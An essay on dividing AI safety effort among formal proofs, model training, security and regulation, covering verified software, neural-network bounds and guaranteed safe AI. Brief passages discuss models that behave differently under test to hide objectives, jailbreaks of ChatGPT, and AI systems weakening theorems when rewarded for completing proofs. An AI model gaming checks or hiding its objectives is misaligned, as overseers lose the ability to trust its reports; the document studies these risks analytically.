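# How to divide AI safety effort among formal guarantees, regulation, security and training methods

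## The four kinds of safety work and the question of dividing effort

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or behaviour the developers never intended. Most of the work falls into four kinds. Mathematicians and computer scientists try to prove that a system, or some of the software around it, cannot do a certain thing. Developers train models to behave well and test whether they do. Security engineers protect the computers that hold the models. Legislators, regulators and auditors set rules and check whether developers follow them. All four kinds draw on limited money, skilled people and time, and every budget divides these somehow, even if nobody deliberately chose the division.

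Dividing effort among the four kinds of safety work is partly an ordinary budgeting problem, but their results are hard to compare. A theorem about a program, a well-trained model, a secure server and an auditor's report each give some reason to expect less harm, although these reasons differ in strength and support different conclusions.

### An example of each

In an Airbus A380, a computer program connects the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces of the wings. If that program makes an arithmetic error or writes to the wrong part of its memory, it may fail in flight. *Verification of Control System Software* (Monniaux and Miné, 2019) describes Astrée, a tool that reads source code and marks each instruction green if it can prove that no such error will occur, red if the error is certain, and orange if it can prove neither. Astrée analyzed the A380's flight-control code in 14 hours with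 no false alarms.

This is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, called the specification, in every case the specification covers. Here the specification is only that the program never has a runtime error, so a program that flew the aircraft into a hillside could still satisfy it. Somebody has to write the specification before any proof can start, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people use the product.

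Training methods shape a language model's behaviour by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that determines what text it produces. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, the developer fits a second model to their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make the preferred sort of reply more likely. Refusal becomes probable, but no line of code forbids the alternative, so the developer finds out how well the training worked by trying the model on many requests. These trials provide behavioural evidence, meaning evidence from observing a model's outputs in tests, which can mislead. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before release, yet users found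 ways round its precautions within a day.

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model elsewhere and retrain it until the refusals disappear. Preventing theft means restricting who can read the weights, encrypting them, and monitoring what leaves the data centre. These measures protect the other safety work from being undone by a thief, but they don't improve the model's behaviour.

The nearest example of the outside audit is in Illinois. *United States*, a survey of new American rules by the lawyer Tam, reports that the state will require annual independent compliance audits of frontier developers (the companies that build the most powerful models) from 2028. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, likens the auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is fair, and it also shows a limit of these audits.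 They establish whether a company followed the rules and its own procedures, but those procedures may still be poor.

A safety case brings these strands together for whoever must decide whether to release a system. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a chatbot, the main claim might be that it gives a novice no real help in making a pathogen. The supporting claims would be that the model refuses such requests (evidence from tests), that outsiders cannot take the weights and remove the refusals (a security review), that the software filtering its replies never lets them through unchecked when it fails (perhaps a proof), and that staff follow the written procedures (an audit). Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to have to make such a case, with numbers in it, rather than only report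 that testers found no problem.

### Three strengths of assurance

Take the plainest property above, that a program does not crash, and ask how well anyone can know it.

Programmers often look for crashes by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of machine-generated input. If nothing goes wrong, they have learned only that the program survived those inputs. Tests of AI models are limited in the same way. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their results as empirical bounds on observable compliance within a specified regime, and treats behaviour outside that regime as unmeasured.

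Behavioural tests can show that a failure exists, since a single crash or usable recipe is enough, but they are weak evidence that a failure is absent. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept behavioural evidence as sufficient to show that a model has some capability, and as often adequate for narrow matters such as demographic bias. They reject it as proof that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that behaves differently under test can leave exactly the same record as a model with nothing to hide. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches a similar view on different grounds, arguing that test scores predict behaviour in use only if the model achieved them through the mechanism the developer wanted, and that the scores cannot reveal the mechanism.

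Testers can make a stronger claim, an estimate of the failure rate, when they sample cases from the same range of conditions in which the system will work. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, from which one may conclude that the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But if failures arrive independently, a car that fails at a rate of exactly one per million miles still has a chance of e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, of passing that test. At 95 per cent confidence, n miles without a failure rule out rates above the λ that solves e^(−λn) = 0.05, which is about 3/n. A million failure-free miles therefore support a bound of about three failures per million miles, and a bound of one per million takes about three million failure-free miles.

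The estimate also holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues note that other motorists might begin to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and then the cars' past record would no longer apply. Deliberate attacks are a worse problem because attackers don't choose requests at random. A failure rate of one in a million offers little reassurance when someone is searching for a request that causes a failure.

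A formal proof can cover every input up to a set size, while testing covers only a sample. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), that it had used its Claude models to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, then sought a proof for each that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all would be impossible. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one bug missed by testing, in an image decoder, that needed about 64 megabytes of input and over two gigabytes of memory to appear.

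A proof that covers all inputs still depends on its stated assumptions. The Anthropic proofs concern programs that run a single thread on one family of processors, inside a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. The specification, the model, the proof checker and the hardware must all be right for a proof to mean anything, and together they are usually called the trusted base. The checker is often the least worrying part. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that ran to about 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean, far more than anyone could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that mathematicians could accept it anyway because a small piece of software, the kernel, checks every step, and programmers have written independent versions of the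 kernel in several languages, so that one version can catch another's mistakes. No comparable device checks whether a specification captures what people wanted. For an AI system that acts on its surroundings, a proof about its effects also depends on a world model, a mathematical description of how its actions change things. The family of proposals known as guaranteed safe AI builds on such models.

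The importance of a safety claim doesn't depend on how strongly it is assured. A proof that a file parser never crashes may be worth less than a mediocre test of whether a model helps with bioweapons.

### What there is to divide, and who divides it

Money is the easiest part of effort to count. *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant-seekers, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave $400 million in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026, though many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses. More funding does not quickly produce more specialists, because training an expert in proof or data-centre security takes more than a few months. Grantmaking also needs staff. The bulletin estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will donate $250 million in 2026 and counts two staff on the work.

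Computing power can be the largest expense. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that gives a customer cryptographic proof of which model wrote a reply. The overhead was about 72 times per graphics processor, and the proof doesn't show whether the reply is harmful. Safety work can also take years. The proof of CompCert, a compiler, took six, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. AI agents have since made such work much faster, which matters a great deal when developers replace their models within months. Political attention is also limited, though harder to measure. In November 2026, several AI safety bills were competing in the United States Congress and none had become law. A legislator who spends a session on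 audits probably hasn't spent it on liability.

These resources are hard to convert into one another, and different decision-makers hold different ones. A laboratory has the model, the engineers and the computers. It can move a team from product work to security next week, or delay a release. Each such choice puts it at some disadvantage to competitors, whom it cannot force to do the same. A funder has money but no authority. It can pay for a proof project or a policy institute but cannot inspect anyone's model weights, so it mainly has to decide which good work would not happen without its funding.

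Governments can compel companies to do safety work. Under New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. The law applies to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The law may have a larger effect through the work it requires of companies' own staff. Companies must publish safety frameworks that address the security of model weights and evaluation by third parties, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so New York's legislature is in effect dividing effort inside laboratories in California. The power to stop a model altogether is rarer. Under a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic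 Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the danger would have to be near-term and to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### Average and marginal value

Whoever divides the effort has to decide where the next unit should go. That depends on each method's marginal value, which is how much the next unit of effort would reduce risk. A method's average value is the total reduction in risk it has achieved divided by all the effort put into it. If R(x) is the reduction in risk from x units of effort, the marginal value is the slope of R at x and the average value is R(x)/x. People who argue about which method is "most important" are usually talking about totals or averages, neither of which determines where the next unit should go.

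Here is an example with invented figures. A laboratory has spent £40 million on security and cut the yearly chance that someone steals its weights from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. It has spent £2 million on outside testing of its model's refusals and cut the yearly chance of serious misuse from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent. Suppose the two harms are equally bad.

| | Total reduction | Average per £1m | Next £1m buys |
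|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 16 points | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
| Outside testing | 0.4 points | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

The next million pounds should go to testing, even though security has so far done forty times as much good in total and twice as much per pound. The laboratory has already bought the cheap, effective locks, but nobody has yet tested the model in most of the world's languages. This is not a reason to cut the security budget, because the laboratory would lose the 16 points if it stopped paying for the locks.

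Comparing what the next £1 million would achieve in each area has two complications. First, some work is useful only when it is finished. A proof that is four-fifths complete certifies nothing, so this comparison will make proof look worthless until it succeeds, and it may be more sensible to assess the whole project. Second, the value of extra money depends on what others spend. If Coefficient Giving does go from $400 million to $1 billion in a year, a smaller donor who had planned to support the same groups may find that the best of them are already funded.

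### The main positions

Dalrymple and colleagues come closest to the view that only proof, or at least a quantitative guarantee derived from an explicit model, is an adequate basis for trusting very capable systems. People who put empirical methods first reply that training and testing work on current models, while nobody can yet write the specification that a proof would need. Others argue that each method misses something and favour a layered mix. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A fourth group wants rules or a slowdown first, so that the technical work has time to catch up. The funder Jaan Tallinn leans that way. His priorities include speed limits, liability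 laws and off-switches, though he also pays for work on safety specifications.

The four positions conflict less than they appear to, because a view about what will suffice in the end doesn't settle what to fund now. Someone who believes that only proof will suffice could still think that this year's next million should go to security, if security is poor and researchers working on proofs already have all the money they can use. Similarly, a sceptic about proof might fund a small verification project simply because so few others do.

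## What can be proved about software and about a neural network

Formal proof gives stronger assurance than testing, but until recently it took so much work that few projects used it. It now takes far less for ordinary software. For neural networks, researchers can still prove only narrow properties of fairly small models, and some of the properties people care about most have no precise statement to prove. A proof small enough to do by hand shows where these limits come from.

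### A proof about a valve

Suppose a chemical plant has a vessel that can safely hold 100 pounds per square inch (psi). An AI system proposes pressure settings and a valve carries them out. An engineer puts a small program, called a filter, between the two. The filter sends the proposed number p to the valve if p is at most 100, and otherwise sends nothing.

The specification is that the valve never receives a number above 100. Formally, for every p, if the filter responds to p by sending q, then q ≤ 100. The proof has two cases. If p ≤ 100, the filter sends p itself, so q = p ≤ 100. If p > 100, the filter sends nothing, so no q can break the rule. Every number falls into one of these cases, so the specification holds for all numbers, including those that no tester would think to try.

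Now suppose the valve reads its settings in bar. The AI system proposes 80, the filter passes it on, and the valve takes the vessel to 80 bar, which is about 1,160 psi and more than eleven times the limit. The proof is still correct, because the specification required only that the valve never receive a number above 100. The engineer had left out the units. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a similar mismatch, when one program reported the thrusters' impulse in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds.

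Adding units to the specification would fix that problem but leave others. A filter that blocks every command also satisfies the specification, but a plant with such a filter can't run. The step "every number falls into one case or the other" also has a gap. It is true of numbers in mathematics, but computers usually store fractions in a format that includes a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. NaN is neither at most 100 nor above 100. The filter happens to block it, because the test p ≤ 100 fails. But a programmer might just as well have written the rule as "if p is above 100, send nothing; otherwise, send p". The proof by cases would read the same, but this filter would pass NaN to the valve.

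### The trusted base

The missing units are a fault in the specification, and the overlooked NaN is a fault in the mathematical model of how the program computes. The specification and the model are part of the trusted base, along with the proof checker and the hardware, and even a careful proof does not protect against errors in these parts.

When verified software fails, the cause usually lies in the trusted base. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems that other researchers had verified. They traced the bugs to false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of a compression library written and verified in the proof language Lean. The tester removed the theorems from the code, in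 case knowing about them made Claude give up early, and then had Claude attack the library overnight. The 105 million runs produced no memory error in the library's own code, but they revealed two bugs outside the proofs. One was in a part for which nobody had written a specification, and the other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

That is a good result for the proofs, since memory errors are the bugs attackers most often exploit. But attackers can exploit bugs on either side of the boundary.

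Hardware is harder to inspect. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let a program learn secrets from traces left by instructions that the processor had executed early and then discarded. Proofs that one program cannot read another's memory have generally assumed a simpler processor that never executes instructions early, so a valid proof does not rule out these leaks.

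In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that a bug report is easier to check than a theorem about all inputs. To check a bug report, a person runs the program on the reported input. A machine can check the theorem's proof, but a person still has to read the definitions beneath it, because one wrong definition can undo the theorem. Keles would therefore drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people state which properties of which program they have proved. "Formally verified filter" would accurately describe the valve, for example, but a plant manager who relied on that phrase could burst the vessel.

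### seL4 and the helicopter

For decades the main objection to formal verification was the amount of work it required. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do exactly what the specification describes, for every input. The work took about 22 person-years, or roughly 400 lines of C per person per year, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long. The Linux kernel has well over 30 million lines of code. At seL4's rate, verifying Linux would take about 76,000 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to size.

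However, a small verified program can protect a large unverified one. The American military research agency DARPA tried this from 2012 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, described in *The HACMS Program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start of the programme, a red team of professional attackers hired by DARPA took over the vehicles without much trouble. On the rebuilt helicopter, the verified kernel seL4 separated the flight-critical software from an ordinary Linux section that handled the camera. The red team had six weeks and started with access to the Linux section, which a real attacker would not normally have. They could damage that section, but they could not get out of it or disturb the flight controls.

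The red team's failure is behavioural evidence, and a better team might have succeeded. It still adds to the proof, because the attackers were free to target the hardware, the configuration and any false assumption, and so tested the trusted base, which the proof assumes is correct. The programme also shows where verification is most useful. The engineers proved that the kernel keeps programs apart, so a fault in the camera software mattered much less, even though nobody had verified Linux.

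### Proofs for 123 libraries

The October 2026 work by Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem covered far more software but proved much less about each piece of it. The team turned fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for testing open-source software, into specifications. Each test has an entry point, a short program that takes a block of bytes and passes it to some of a library's functions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property to prove was that the compiled program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote proofs of this property for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them. Anthropic said the work took a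 few weeks.

Theorem and Anthropic worked on compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs. Keles gives two advantages of this approach. First, the team didn't have to trust the compiler. Compilers have many bugs, and a proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler translated the source correctly. Second, one model of the processor works for every programming language. However, the team did have to trust its models of the processor and of how Linux treats a running program, neither of which is small.

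Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and RBC-Ukraine both put the proofs' total length at 180 million lines, while Keles writes of a billion. RBC-Ukraine adds that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines. At that length, 239 proofs would total about 143 million lines, so 180 million looks more likely than a billion.

| | What the proof covers | Length of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
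| seL4 | The full behaviour of 8,700 lines of C | about 200,000 lines | about 22 person-years |
| CompCert, a C compiler | That compiled programs behave as their source code does | about 100,000 lines | 6 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem | No crash at 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB | about 180 million lines | a few weeks, with a team |

A typical proof by Claude is about three times as long as the original proof of seL4, though it establishes a much weaker property. Lines in different proof languages aren't strictly comparable, and proofs about machine code are naturally long. Length also matters less than it used to, because neither writing nor checking the proofs takes much of a person's time.

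The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine. They include a counter that could drop below zero and cause the program to write outside its memory during decompression, a flaw in the widely used XML parser libexpat, and an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of file operations. Claude patched bugs it found and proved the property for the corrected code. Fuzzers had been testing these libraries for years, so the bugs are good evidence that the proofs catch errors that testing misses.

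The guarantee for the 123 verified libraries covers only the functions that the 239 entry points call. It also assumes a fixed memory budget and a RISC-V processor, but most servers and phones use x86 or Arm processors, so they run different compiled code. A decompression library that returned the wrong file every time, without crashing, would still pass. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the trusted components, proofs for the targets that needed no changes, and specifications for the targets it could not prove, and that it has invited outsiders to check the work. The invitation is valuable because the main risk is now a mistake in the trusted components, which only a careful reader will catch.

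In another project from the same year, described in *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), a coding agent wrote security software and its proofs together. Philipp supervised the agent but wrote none of the code. The agent produced 77,700 lines, including an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. An automatic prover proved 49,280 small statements, called proof obligations, that must all hold if the program is to meet its specification. Supervision cost between a twentieth and a fortieth of what verification by hand would have, but the proofs still missed several critical defects.

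### Deciding what to prove

Machines now write proofs quickly even when the mathematics is hard. Anthropic reports that Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Everyday engineering proofs are also taking less work. The blockchain developer Category Labs spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving, in Rocq, that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. The company now guesses that AI agents would bring this below one week, but it has not repeated the work.

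Mathematicians have agreed on the one-line statement of Fermat's theorem for more than three centuries, but software has no such agreed statement of what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, someone has to decide whether the queue must return items in order, never make one part of the program wait for another, or only avoid corrupting memory. They also have to decide whether the computer may run out of memory halfway through. A proof of the wrong property helps nobody. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that expertise still matters, but they back the claim with measurements.

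Some problems with proofs about software concern the model of the program. In the SysMoBench benchmark, Claude had to write a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps several computers in agreement. It essentially gave the textbook description of Raft, the algorithm Etcd uses. The description passed every automatic check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across leading models, the descriptions scored close to 100 per cent on syntax and about 46 per cent on agreement with the real program.

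Others concern the theorem. In a test from FaithformBench, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false statement to translate into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The system's translation made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from a condition that can never hold, so the false statement became provable. In another study, 89.5 per cent of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5 per cent meant the same as the original. Asking a second AI model to review the specifications helps only partly. In a study of program specifications, such reviewers missed a quarter of the failures.

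The danger grows if developers reward an AI system for completing proofs, because weakening the theorem is often easier than finding the bug. Even a small slip can change what a theorem means. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal used Claude to formalize thirty pages of new cryptography, and the errors he found were in the trusted definitions, where Claude had put quantifiers in the wrong order. Such a swap can turn "for every lock there is a key that opens it" into "there is a key that opens every lock", and only a reader who knows which one the designer meant will notice. Dalal recommends that people write these definitions by hand.

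An Anthropic experiment reported in December 2026 comes closest to measuring how much a specification helps in finding bugs. The researchers collected 21 known logic bugs, nine from the database SQLite and twelve from image and compression software. A logic bug makes software break a rule it should follow, though the software may not crash. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the model Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before the fix and had three attempts at each bug, with up to 1,000 test inputs per attempt. It succeeded if any input made the old and corrected versions behave differently. In half of the trials the researchers told the model which rule the software should obey, and in the other half it had to work out the rule from the code.

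| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

An informal correctness proof is an argument in ordinary language that the code obeys the rule, and a step that can't be justified points to a bug. The model could reason its way to every bug once it knew the rule, but it missed most of them without it. The researchers also tried symbolic execution, which treats inputs as algebraic unknowns. It found nothing from the code alone. With the rule supplied, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the code, and the symbolic engine confirmed two of them.

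This probably overstates the value of specifications. Out of the hundreds of rules the software is supposed to follow, the researchers supplied exactly the one it broke, which is a strong hint about where to look. A person writing specifications for new software doesn't know which one will matter. It is also unclear how long the difficulty will last. In the trials where models reviewed code using only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and the newer Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since the newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing any code. But of the nine bugs that no model recognized, Sonnet 4.5 still found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

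Sometimes a specification is already available. When programmers translate a program from one language to another, the old program defines what the new one should do. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes source code in Rocq, generates the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy, and grades an AI model's attempts against it. The Anthropic proofs used a similar shortcut, since nearly all software is required not to crash, but neither shortcut helps with software whose purpose is new.

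Ten years ago, a grant for formal verification mostly paid people to write proofs. The same grant now does more good if it pays people who understand a system well enough to state what it must never do, and others to check that statement.

### Putting bounds on a neural network

A neural network is also a program, and its basic operations are simple. It multiplies numbers by its weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function and repeats. The fixed function is often ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network has no pointers that could refer to the wrong memory and no loops that might never end.

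If a single artificial neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, two calculations are enough to prove bounds on its output. The value of 2a − b is smallest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. It is largest when a is largest and b is smallest, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output lies in [0.5, 1.1] for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

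To verify a whole network, one can carry such intervals through every layer. This is fast, but the intervals soon become much too wide. For example, suppose there is a second neuron, ReLU(2a + b), whose output lies in [0.9, 1.5] by the same reasoning, and the next layer subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's. The interval method uses only the two ranges, so it gives a smallest result of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and a largest of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The true result is (2a + b) − (2a − b) = 2b, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The computed interval is three times too wide because the method ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same a and b. If the output is required to stay positive, the network meets the requirement but the method can't prove it. If every layer tripled the error in this way, an interval after ten layers would be about 59,000 times too wide.

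Better methods keep track of the algebra, so the a's cancel. This works well as long as each ReLU's input stays on one side of zero. When a neuron's input might be positive or negative, an exact method has to account for both cases, and n such neurons give up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 neurons this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most of the combinations without examining them, but no known method always avoids the exponential growth. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems with no known efficient general method.

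The same work verified networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. There were 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons and only five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. One of the proved properties was that whenever an intruder is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays on the desired side of a fixed threshold. An aviation engineer can read that property and agree that it is desirable, which is much easier because each of the five inputs has a clear meaning.

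Image classifiers are harder to specify, because nobody can define "a picture of a dog" as a range of pixel values. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that if the network labels a certain photograph correctly, it gives the same label to every image that differs from the photograph by less than some small amount. The proof doesn't cover a different photograph of the same dog, because its pixel values differ by far more than that. The international competition for verification tools has tested them on changes to individual pixels in the input to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. VGG-16 is among the largest networks for which such tools attempt exact proofs.

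Larger networks can be given a statistical guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter added random noise to many copies of an image, classified them all and took the most common answer. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the original image can alter the result. The margin is estimated from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known probability of being wrong. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier was both correct and provably stable for 49 per cent of images against changes of size up to 0.5, where size is the square root of the sum of squared changes and each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in an image, alters each value by about a third of the smallest step that an ordinary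 image file can record.

Results about transformers, the type of network behind language models, are more modest. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained very small transformers to pick out the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower bounds on how often they succeed. (Gross and Agrawal also co-wrote the Anthropic work on libraries.) One way to get such a bound is to run the model on every possible input. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 17 million inputs, which a computer can manage. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 fragments, which is too many to check. The researchers also found shorter proofs by using knowledge of how the model works inside. Understanding more of the mechanism allowed shorter proofs, though shortening a proof generally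 weakened the bound.

Large open language models have hundreds of billions of weights, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Nobody appears to have proved a useful property of the behaviour of any such model as a whole.

### Why "is honest" has no proof

Even if a machine could prove any true statement about a neural network of any size, using it to check whether a model is honest would require someone to define "honest" as a condition on the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

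Honesty is hard to specify formally. Requiring every sentence the model produces to be true would take a formal definition of truth for every English sentence, including those about next week's weather or someone's marriage. It would also be the wrong property, since a person who sincerely repeats a mistake is honest. A better specification is that the model never asserts what it believes to be false, but this requires a formula that takes the network's internal numbers and returns its beliefs. Researchers train small classifiers to estimate something like this, but these are themselves neural networks fitted to examples. A proof that a model's output always agrees with such a classifier would be a proof about the classifier, and whether the classifier detects beliefs at all would remain an empirical question.

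The specifications that people can write precisely tend not to capture what they care about. For example, "the model never outputs this exact recipe for a nerve agent" is precise. A filter a few lines long can enforce it, and the proof would be no harder than the one about the valve. But a model that outputs a paraphrase of the recipe would also satisfy the specification. Properties such as "is helpful", "does not manipulate" and "has no hidden goals" also lack adequate definitions, which more computing power would not provide.

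Engineers can still prove a good deal about the software around a model. The code that runs the model, limits its permissions and records what it does is ordinary software, with requirements they can state. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want to go further and prove limits on a system's effects in the world.

### What undecidability rules out

Some critics think formal guarantees of AI safety are mathematically impossible. They usually cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

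Suppose a perfect checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever send the valve a number above 100. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P, discards its output, and sends 101 if P finishes. The second program breaks the limit exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so the perfect checker can't exist.

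*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies this argument to AI. An algorithm that decided whether any given program would harm people would also decide whether any given program finishes, so no such algorithm can exist. The mathematics is right, but it concerns a checker that must be correct about every program. Someone deploying a program needs a proof only about that one program, and can refuse to run any program that lacks one.

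Useful checkers already work this way. Astrée, the tool that analyzed the A380's flight-control code, raises an alarm whenever it can't rule out an error. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier checks small programs before they run inside the kernel and rejects any it can't prove safe, including some that are harmless. Programmers accept this and rewrite their code until it passes. In practice, mistakes in the checker have caused them more trouble than the theorem has. Anthropic found more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier in the same research on logic bugs, Help Net Security reports.

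Rice's theorem also does not apply to a single pass through a neural network of fixed size, because the computation always ends and the number of possible inputs is finite. A checker could in principle try every input, but this would take too much computation, as the figure of 10¹⁰⁰ shows. The theorem becomes relevant again for an AI agent that writes programs and runs them without a time limit.

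In *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues accept the impossibility result and propose to design around it. A developer would assemble a system from components with proved properties and require it to stop after a bounded time, rather than build it first and then ask whether it is safe. The developers of seL4 did something similar on a small scale when they wrote the kernel so that they could prove things about it, giving up features of C that make proofs difficult, such as calling functions through pointers.

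This reply is weaker for neural networks than for kernels, because developers don't write a network's weights. Training produces them, and ordinary training favours performance over provability. Developers can also train for provability by penalizing loose interval bounds, but so far this has greatly reduced accuracy. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma and colleagues, 2023) reports results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. At a common strength of disturbance, up to 8 steps out of 255 in every colour value, the network labelled about 53 per cent of the test images correctly and was provably robust on about 35 per cent. Ordinary networks label more than 95 per cent correctly, but without any proof of robustness.

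## Guarantees about what an AI system does in the world

The filter in the chemical plant guarantees which numbers reach the valve. The plant's owners care about the pressure in the vessel, which also depends on the supply, the temperature and how the valve responds. To prove anything about the pressure, an engineer needs a mathematical description of both the plant and the program. Dalrymple and colleagues want such descriptions, and proofs based on them, for AI systems in general. This approach works where a few equations capture nearly everything that matters, as they do for a car keeping to its lane, but nobody can write such equations for some of the harms people fear most from AI.

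### One action, from proposal to proof

Suppose the vessel is at 80 psi, its limit is still 100 psi, and an AI system proposes a target of 90 psi for the next hour. Under the guaranteed safe AI framework, the plant acts on the proposal only if a verifier can prove that it meets a safety specification, given a world model.

The world model describes what the action will do. Suppose engineers have found that each minute the valve closes half the gap between the pressure and the target, while changes in temperature and supply add or remove at most 3 psi. If p is the pressure now, s the target and w the disturbance, the pressure a minute later is

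p′ = p + ½(s − p) + w, with w between −3 and 3.

The safety specification is that p never exceeds 100 during the hour.

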